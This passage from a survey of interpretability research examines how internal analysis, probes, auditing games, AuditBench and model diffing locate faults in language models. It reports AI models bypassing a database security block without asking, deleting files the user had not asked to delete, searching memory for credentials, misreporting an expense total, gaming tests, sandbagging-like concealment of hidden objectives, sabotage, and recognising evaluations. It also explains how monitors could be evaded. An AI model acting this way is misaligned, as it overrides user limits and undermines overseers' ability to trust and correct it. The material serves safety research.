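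In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the top 100 by change in activity. Their average effect was also larger. The researchers expect the older method, ranking by change in activity, to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when many latents change for unrelated reasons.

The same latent had the highest attribution in both studies. It responds most strongly to long, emotional political arguments and favours words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering with this "provocative" latent increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent that either method selected. This link was not obvious from the two behaviours themselves. Perhaps the model was drifting towards an exaggerated style that suits both, but the studies do not trace how the latent leads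 to either.

This evidence again helped to locate a cause. The researchers needed samples of bad behaviour before they could begin, so behavioural testing had already found the problems. A developer who only wanted to stop the behaviour could also have used the same pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the good ones. But the researchers found that both problems share a latent, which gives the developer a reason to retest for one after fixing the other.

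### Invented answers and mental arithmetic

Attribution graphs explain in more detail why a model sometimes invents an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, latents for declining to answer were active by default. A familiar name activated latents for known answers, which suppressed the latents for declining. The model could therefore say which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. When they artificially activated the latents for known answers, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

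When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name but gave a famous paper that he did not write. The graph suggests that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model lacked the answer. Anyone who looked up the paper would have noticed the mistake, but the graph helped to locate a cause. That cause suggests testing the model with questions about people whose names are well known but whose work is not. Lindsey and colleagues did not retrain the model to see whether changing this mechanism would reduce invented answers in general.

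The same model added 36 and 59 correctly, so a behavioural test would have found no error. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This description is partly right, because one of the graph's two paths combines the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. However, the graph shows no separate step that carries a 1 to the next column. The model probably learned how to explain addition from texts written by people, but learned to add in some other way.

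In this case, the internal trace revealed a fault in the model's explanation of its method. A tester could instead look for unusual error patterns across many sums, but that would be slow and might not work if the model rarely made mistakes. The trace covers only one kind of sum in one model, so we can't infer from it how often models misdescribe their reasoning in other tasks.

### Internal analysis before a release

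Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it and what risks they found. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included experiments on whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised it was being tested. When the developers suppressed some of the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often. Testers who looked only at the model's behaviour could not have run this check.

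Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger effort. During post-training, when a model practises tasks and receives rewards, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and checked them for latents associated with concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. Software flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. This threshold also flags about one in 100 ordinary transcripts for each latent, so another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the harmless ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

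In one case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a latent related to guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, so it would have passed a test of the result. But Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere, much as training on insecure code had made GPT-4o malicious.

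Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring had revealed. This is the closest evidence here that internal analysis prevented a failure in a commercial model. The effect of the monitoring is hard to judge because nobody trained a comparison model without the fixes. The internal evidence was mainly useful for noticing problems. In other flagged transcripts, the suspicious actions were visible in the text, such as searching the file system for grading criteria. Software that read the transcripts could have caught those actions too, though the latents may have helped reviewers find these transcripts among many harmless ones.

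Anthropic did not use the latents' activity as a direct training signal. This was probably wise, because penalising that activity might teach a model to misbehave without activating the latents, much as penalising written plans to cheat had taught a model to stop writing them down.

The company also investigated why early versions of the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. It cut real transcripts off just before the action, then had the model continue them many times while steering it with directions for different emotions and traits. Directions for calm emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Directions for frustration and paranoia, or for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. A developer relying on the ordinary meaning of these words would probably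 not have seen calmness as a risk.

Steering did not always have a simple effect. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Subtracting a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do its task by ordinary means, but adding the latent also reduced the searching, because the model more often identified the action as dangerous and refused. In some other settings, weak steering made the bad action more likely and stronger steering made it less likely, so a developer could easily make matters worse by choosing the wrong strength.

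Training data explained some of these faults better than latents did. Anthropic compared the model before and after post-training and found that it cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often afterwards. Anthropic could not attribute these changes to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour could change during training. But searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad transcripts sometimes turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. This search is a direct way to locate the cause, and it gives developers candidate examples to correct.

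The strongest reason to look inside the model was again that it might recognise a test. Anthropic used software that translates activations into short descriptions, along with a separate classifier. In automated tests of behaviour, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised an evaluation, mostly without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real use inside the company showed such signs. This helps developers check a repair, because a repaired model may pass a test by recognising it. But the translated descriptions are weaker evidence than an intervention. Anthropic classes the translator as non-mechanistic and warns that its descriptions can contain invented details, although a concept that appears in them repeatedly is more likely to be present.

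Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, not because of anything in its activations. In its later card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware that they were transgressive. The behaviour had persisted even though the developers knew of the problem and the model seemed aware of it.

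Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, applies the same kind of translation to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Most came from an early version of the model. In one, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that it would count a receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap, but its final report gave the doubled total without mentioning the overlap. Meanwhile, the translated activations included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although the task had not mentioned a grader.

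In another transcript, a security policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a database, and the model used a workaround without asking the user. The translation suggested that the model represented the user as having already approved the deletion. The evasion was visible in the transcript itself, but the internal evidence matters for finding its cause. A model that wrongly represents an action as approved may need different training from one that represents it as unapproved and proceeds anyway. However, the translation could be mistaken, and Anthropic does not link these findings to any particular change in the model's training or release.

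### Stopping a trait from forming

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, tried to prevent bad traits rather than correct them afterwards. They studied malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts in two small open models. To find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, they told the model to show the trait in some prompts and avoid it in others, then subtracted the average activations on the second set of answers from those on the first. This method needs a description of the trait but no sparse autoencoder (SAE).

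Subtracting the direction from a finished model reduced the trait but could also make the model worse at other tasks. The researchers then tried adding the direction during fine-tuning. Suppose the model can best fit some malicious answers by moving its activations 3 units in the "evil" direction. Normally, training changes the weights to produce that shift. If software adds the 3 units during training, the weights change less, and when the software stops adding them, the activations return to roughly where they were. In the experiments, adding the direction during training limited the growth of the trait and did less damage to general ability than subtracting it afterwards.

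This is prevention, but in small models that the researchers had deliberately trained on bad data. It also addresses only traits that someone has thought of in advance, and the model may still learn the wrong answers in that data. Removing the bad examples would deal with both problems, if the developer could find them, and the directions can help with finding them. The researchers used the directions to predict which examples would strengthen a trait, and flagged some that did not look harmful to a person and that a language model acting as judge had missed.

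Steering a finished model is less dependable. Barez and colleagues report that directions computed from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and that prompting often controls behaviour better than intervening on the model's internals. Steering also produces no error message when it stops working, so a developer who relies on it has to keep testing the model's behaviour.

### Monitors and simple probes

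Software can also monitor activations while people use a model, and stop or flag an answer when the activations look wrong. This could help developers notice faults that never appear in the text. The monitor might track latents, connections in a circuit or unusual patterns of activity, or it might be a probe, which takes far fewer resources to build than an SAE.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to an open Google model. A simple linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Single SAE latents did poorly. A detector that combined several latents fitted the training prompts but was clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts.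 Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded useful information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

This is a good reason to use a probe for a known fault with plenty of labelled examples. It is a weaker reason for faults that nobody has described yet, since a probe needs examples to learn from. OpenAI's researchers did not know that a toxic persona was involved until they found it with the SAE, and Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions. A developer might sensibly use latents to form a hypothesis about a fault, then train a probe to detect it. Neither method would necessarily be better than a text classifier, at least when the harmful intent is plain in the text.

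Barez and colleagues note three other problems with monitors: a developer must choose which of millions of latents to watch, legitimate reasoning can look suspicious, and a model may learn to avoid activating the monitored latents. A person who knows which latents a monitor uses could also try to write prompts that do not activate them.

### Editing what a model knows

To correct a wrong or dangerous fact in a model, developers might try to find where the fact is stored and change the weights there. ROME, a method from 2022, does this in two steps. The first, causal tracing, adds noise to a prompt so that the model no longer recalls the fact, then restores the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back. The second changes that layer's weights so that the prompt produces a new answer.

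In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer helps in choosing which layer to edit. For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relation. Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. They reached much the same conclusion with several versions of the editing task.

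The tracing could still be correct. If one layer adds 5 to some quantity in the residual stream, editing a different layer to subtract 5 can cancel it, even though the second layer had nothing to do with producing the 5. Locating a cause and choosing a repair therefore require separate evidence. In this case, a developer could have skipped the tracing and tried editing different layers.

Early editing methods such as ROME also damaged models' general abilities, but Barez and colleagues report that newer methods, such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have greatly reduced this damage. PISCES, which erases a whole concept instead of changing a single fact, does use internal evidence in the repair. It finds the latents associated with the concept, identifies the parts of the weights that contain them, and rewrites those parts with the latents reversed. In tests, this reduced models' accuracy on the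 concept to near chance and largely preserved their other abilities. However, prompts that nobody has tried may still retrieve some of the knowledge.

Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, the models still resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Filtering required no explanation of the models' internals, but it is useful only to developers who can afford to train a model from the start, and it cannot stop the finished model from looking the information up online.

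## How far can a mechanistic account be believed?

How far a mechanistic account can be believed depends on the specific claim. OpenAI's researchers could make three claims about their "toxic persona" latent, each harder to support than the last.

### Three claims about one latent

The weakest claim is that the latent is active when the model misbehaves. To support it, researchers have to compare the latent's activity in bad and good answers, because a latent that is always active would also be active when the model misbehaves. Even a clear difference would show only that the latent's activity correlates with the misbehavior.

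A stronger claim is that changing the latent changes the behaviour. To test it, researchers have to intervene on the latent and rule out the possibility that any change of that size would have disrupted the model. They can check this by moving the activations equally far in a random direction.

The strongest claim is that the latent is the mechanism and nothing important is missing. If that were true, removing the latent would remove the behaviour on new inputs as well as familiar ones, and the account would correctly predict the results of experiments that nobody had used to build it. The toxic persona latent does not meet this standard. Subtracting it did not fully suppress misalignment in the model trained on bad legal information, so something else must have contributed to that model's misalignment.

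### Are the latents really in the model?

An SAE gives a developer only an incomplete reconstruction of a model's activations. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but the share of variance explained does not show how much of the model's behaviour is missing. Suppose a layer's activations vary along two independent directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second, and an SAE captures only the first. It explains 90% of the variance, but if the model's refusals depend only on the second direction, the SAE has lost everything relevant to them. A milder loss of this kind would explain why Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent did worse on reconstructed activations than on the originals.

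The latents also depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same model and data, but with different random starting weights, learned different sets of latents. In one comparison, SAEs trained on an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta shared only about 30% of their latents. A latent that appears in only one run isn't necessarily an error. One SAE might have a single latent for dogs and another a latent for each breed, and both could describe the model fairly. But a developer who plans to act on a latent should check whether a second SAE learns it too.

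A latent or neuron can also seem to change its meaning when the text changes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a latent for refusing requests that researchers had identified in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a similar problem with a neuron in BERT. The sentences that activated it most strongly in one dataset shared a clear pattern, but quite different sentences, without that pattern, activated it in another.

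Some readable latents do not reflect anything the model has learned. Researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, a check similar to the randomisation test for saliency maps. The usual overall scores for SAEs were often too similar to distinguish these untrained networks from trained ones. One possible reason is that text has structure of its own, which a random network largely preserves. The word "bridge" enters an untrained network as the same list of numbers every time, so an SAE can easily find a latent that responds to it. Some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score doesn't show which ones. Interventions are more informative, because an untrained network has not learned to produce language and so could not be steered into talking like a villain.

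### From an effect to a mechanism

Steering shows what a part can do, which may not be what it normally does, as in the subtraction network. The direction an engineer chooses can also be misleading.

Suppose a network that scores patients' risk has two activations. The first is 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else. The second is always 0. Of the two, only the second affects the score, so asthma has no effect on it. An engineer who doesn't know this tests the diagonal direction, which combines the two activations equally. Activity along the diagonal is higher for patients with asthma, so the diagonal seems to represent asthma. The engineer then patches this direction from a patient with asthma into the run for a patient without it. Both activations rise from 0 to 0.5, and the score changes because the second one has changed.

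Both of the weaker claims are now true of the diagonal, since it is more active for patients with asthma and changing it changes the score. But the model does not use asthma. The engineer could discover the mistake by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing that the score stays the same, so an ordinary test of the inputs is useful even alongside a white-box experiment.

Several circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a network might have two identical hidden units, *u* and *v*, each computing ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and an output of 10(*u* + *v*), capped at 10. If the inputs *a* and *b* can only be 0 or 1, the output is 10 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Switching off *v* changes no outputs, so *u* appears to be the whole circuit, but switching off *u* instead makes *v* appear to be the whole circuit. Each unit is sufficient for the behaviour but neither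 is necessary, so a developer who removed only *u* to prevent the output of 10 would fail, because *v* would still produce it.

Real models also have backup components. In 2022, researchers traced how a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When they switched off the attention heads that normally copy the name "Mary" into the answer, other heads did much of the copying instead.

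Even when researchers have found the right part of a model, they may misread what it does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that in the data used to study the model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model is biased. Researchers could find out which reading is right by testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor, but not by using more data of the same kind.

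Published case studies can give too favourable an impression of how often tracing works. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers demonstrating a method can choose prompts where tracing worked, but a developer investigating a failure has to explain the prompt on which the model failed. A successful trace may also apply only to a narrow task. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that were involved in one task. Those parts explained the model's performance less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

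### Predictions that can fail

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that latents often do not behave like machine parts, which engineers expect to do the same job every day and to have predictable effects when replaced. It gives three reasons: changing one latent may affect several behaviours; the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one; and several latents may each seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

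In Claude Mythos Preview, adding the latent for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the search for login credentials, and so did subtracting it. This shows how hard it can be to predict the effects of changing a latent.

The paper's proposed remedy is to make claims that an experiment could prove wrong. "This latent is related to malice" is too vague to be proved wrong. A better claim would be that subtracting the latent at a stated strength will reduce malicious answers to below 1% on 200 new questions, that accuracy on medical questions will fall by no more than one percentage point, and that a random direction of the same length will have neither effect. Anthropic's study of mental arithmetic contained a small test of this kind, in which the answer 91 ruled out one account of how the model finds the last digit.

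According to the paper, an explanation needs more evidence when nobody knows what the fault is. If the model's answers look correct, developers have no obvious error to check the explanation against, so they need to find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on altered inputs. To anticipate failures before a release, they would need to predict from the explanation which inputs will cause them, and then test those inputs.

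Not every use of a mechanistic explanation needs to meet this high standard. A developer who uses a latent only as a clue, then repairs the training data and tests the repaired model's behaviour, loses little if the clue was wrong. The standard matters much more when the explanation is meant to show something that behavioural tests cannot, such as whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

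### Can anyone explain a whole network?

Hendrycks and Hiscott believe that a complete mechanistic explanation is probably out of reach. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A shorter explanation has to leave something out, likely the unusual cases, where failures often occur.

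The argument about size is a persuasive objection to explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one to explaining a single failure, which may involve a small part of the model. The point about unusual cases still applies, since a developer who understands how a model usually refuses dangerous requests may not understand why one prompt gets past it.

Their survey of the field's record is less convincing. They say that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", but one of their five examples is saliency maps, which are post-hoc explanations. They wrote in May 2025, before OpenAI traced emergent misalignment to persona latents and Anthropic reported fixing training problems that internal monitoring had revealed. They also recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop and which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.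 Barez and colleagues would count such interventions as mechanistic evidence, so the disagreement is partly about how much detail to aim for.

Other researchers still pursue what they call ambitious interpretability, a full understanding of how neural networks work. They compare it to watching a program's internal state in a debugger instead of guessing from a few printed messages. They also hope a deep understanding will carry over to future models, whereas a control method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

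Their evidence is that circuits have become simpler while the tests have become stricter. The 2022 circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLP blocks. More recent circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. To test these circuits, researchers replace everything outside them with its average over all kinds of training text. The older test used averages over examples of the same task, which can help the circuit because, if every example is about two people and a gift, the averages already contain that information.

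However, the researchers trained these models from scratch to be easier to interpret. The results show that people can build small networks with circuits they can follow, which is different from tracing circuits in a commercial model that nobody designed to be interpretable. Supporters expect to extend the approach to existing models, but they acknowledge that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding they can devise.

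Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) is more optimistic about ordinary models. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped to popularise the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. In his view, most neurons have one central meaning with related offshoots, and superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first using an SAE to separate the concepts.

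The V-shape account has the merit that it can fail. Anyone can show the neuron new objects with and without that shape. The broader figures are harder to judge:

| Model | Cammarata's estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | About 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, a larger open model | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

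(A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the poles are these two sides.)

In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the difference between 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". One person could call this a single meaning that had spread, and another could call it three. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a study of neurons in language and vision models, makes the general point that such judgements depend on the inputs, the evaluation method and the level of detail.

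Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still mix concepts. He also objects that, even if the percentages were right, knowing what each neuron usually represents would not reveal everything the network can do with combinations of neurons. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks.

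Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B figures as preliminary. A technical companion paper is still to come. He suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this "highly speculative".

### Showing that nothing else is there

One careful experiment can identify a cause of a model's behavior. If removing a latent stops the model from giving a dangerous answer, and equally large random changes do not, the latent mattered for that answer, even if researchers know little about the rest of the model. To rule out other causes, they would have to account for what their SAE missed, inputs they did not try, and combinations of parts that look harmless individually.

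There are too many combinations of latents to test them all. An SAE with 2 million latents has about 2 trillion pairs. Testing latents one at a time takes only 2 million tests, but it can miss two causes when each compensates for the loss of the other, as in the network with two identical units.

A complete list of latents might not solve the problem either. According to *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, such a list would describe a model fully only if the model did all its computing with separate basic features and each feature matched a concept that people can understand. The first condition could hold without the second, and a complete list would then contain many entries that nobody could understand. Anthropic's Chris Olah, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark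 matter".

A developer who finds a latent for deception, and shows that suppressing it makes the model more honest, has learned that the latent contributes to the model's dishonesty. The developer learns much less from a search that finds no such latent, unless tests on models with known deceptive behaviour have shown how often the same search misses one.

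## Which approach finds hidden behaviour when both are tried on the same models?

Researchers can run an auditing game to measure how often a search for hidden behaviour fails. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it. The first group knows the answer, so it can check the auditors' conclusions.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to please reward models, the AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It then exploited the other five too, which suggests that it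 had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. It had also learned not to admit this aim.

After open investigation, the teams received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The decisive step was finding a small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then get the full list by reading that data or by asking the model what it knew about reward models. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, but the teams' access to the model also varied, so the missing data may not be the only reason it failed.

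The best-performing team found the relevant data after one researcher worked with an SAE for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active latents. One of them responded most strongly to training documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found the documents equally well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the SAE was not necessary for this step.

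Examining the model's latents was more useful than searching its training data for explaining a particular behaviour. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But when the model wrote such a recipe, the active latents included some about reward-model errors. By switching these latents on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate, which a search of the data can't show. The researchers already knew the answer when they ran this comparison, though, so it doesn't show that an auditor would have picked out the right latents.

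Prompting also provided clues. When auditors wrote the first words of the model's answer, the rest sometimes showed that the model was avoiding any mention of reward models. In an online discussion of the Anthropic paper, one author pointed out that the model's training documents had stated the objective openly, which may have made it easier to draw out. Even with an empty prompt, 2.4% of samples contained information about the errors. A fault that arises by accident might leave no such documents for auditors to find or descriptions for the model to repeat.

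In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on its early ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. But the developers had also used this game while building the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

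### AuditBench

One model and four teams are too few to rank tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The 14 planted behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each appears in four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it, and two from conversations that demonstrate it. In each pair, one model conceals the behaviour more strongly than the other.

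The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one other tool. At the end it submits ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. This is a lenient standard, since a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was correct. The agent ran 16 times for each model and configuration, about 11,600 runs in all.

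| Additional tool | Reads or changes activations? | Success across all models |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied questions with the first words of the answer supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt itself | No | 34.5–35.0% |
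| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

(The Sheshadri and colleagues blog post gives about 37% for chat alone. The table uses figures from the paper, whose experiments the researchers repeated after correcting an error in some models' training data.)

The three best tools use a second AI model to write 20 or 100 different prompts at a time. The same techniques gave no advantage when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so most of the benefit came from automating the work and varying the prompts.

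Text completion succeeded in 58% of runs on average, but in about 85% on models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. This may be because continuing a text resembles the way the first group learned its behaviours. On the models that were hardest to audit, which were trained on conversations and had stronger concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse.

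Five of the tools used the model's internals: the SAE, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates activations from a middle layer into likely words), and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations). On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had weaker concealment, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same level of concealment but were trained on conversations. On the models with stronger concealment, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

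For some behaviours, internal tools made a large difference. One model criticised AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in eight, after latents about AI governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14 (88%). (The blog post gives 88% against 0%.) But with two of the tools that supplied varied prompts, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

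None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered the behaviour. Another tool had the model write users' messages, and the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

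### When the evidence does not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by showing a tool's output to another model and asking whether the output revealed the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well in this test but did not help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap. They suggest three causes.

One problem is that the agent did not use its tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could supply the first words of an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

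Tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from the summaries. This helped them recognise a tendency to agree with mistaken users, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering towards honesty was more misleading, because it often made models report faults they did not have.

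The third cause is that the agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for this kind of cheating. The agent also misread Petri's summaries of conversations, mistaking one model's growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation for flattery.

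A person can sometimes find sabotage that an automated auditor's overall results miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor tested all five through conversations, but its overall report and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged individual conversations in which the other two committed sabotage, but these were lost among thousands of others when it combined the results. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. He does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

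### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with a reference, usually the model it was fine-tuned from. This is often practical for open models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that when a third party has adapted a model, the original is in many cases public.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two such methods on AuditBench, one of which uses the weights. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and splits the difference Δ*W* into a sum:

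Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to activations along one direction, *v*, and adds to the output along another, *u*, with strength σ. The method keeps only the first term, which has the largest σ. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, this can preserve the planted behaviour while discarding the effects of the training that concealed it.

The other method, adversarial decoding, needs only the models' output scores. It amplifies the difference between the scores that the fine-tuned model and the reference give each possible next token. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a similar, earlier method that makes rare behaviours appear more often. Suppose one word scores 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the reference, while another scores 4 in both. Adding three times the difference to the fine-tuned score raises the first word to 8 and leaves the second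 at 4. If these are the only two words, the first word's probability rises from 12% to 98%.

The weight-based method did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding matched the weight-based method's performance and also worked without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead.

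Other comparisons have had similar results. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a method based on a language model did about as well as one based on SAEs, and typically described the differences in more abstract terms. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that simple agents can reliably find interesting differences between models by writing their own prompts, whereas a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences. So far, examining internals has shown no clear advantage over comparing outputs. Both approaches can reveal what changed between two models, but not a fault the models share.

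### A contest that included feature attribution

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tested feature attribution and an internal method on the same models. One team trained pairs of small image classifiers. In each pair, one classifier had learned to label any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures. A second team had to identify the faulty one.

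| Method | Hint | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | None | 11 of 15 |
| Crosscoder | None listed | 9 of 15 |
| Small adversarial changes to the pixels | None | 82% |
| Small adversarial changes to the pixels | Trucks are overrepresented in the faulty model's training data | 100% |
| Random noise | None | 58% |
| Random noise | Trucks are overrepresented in the faulty model's training data | 54% |

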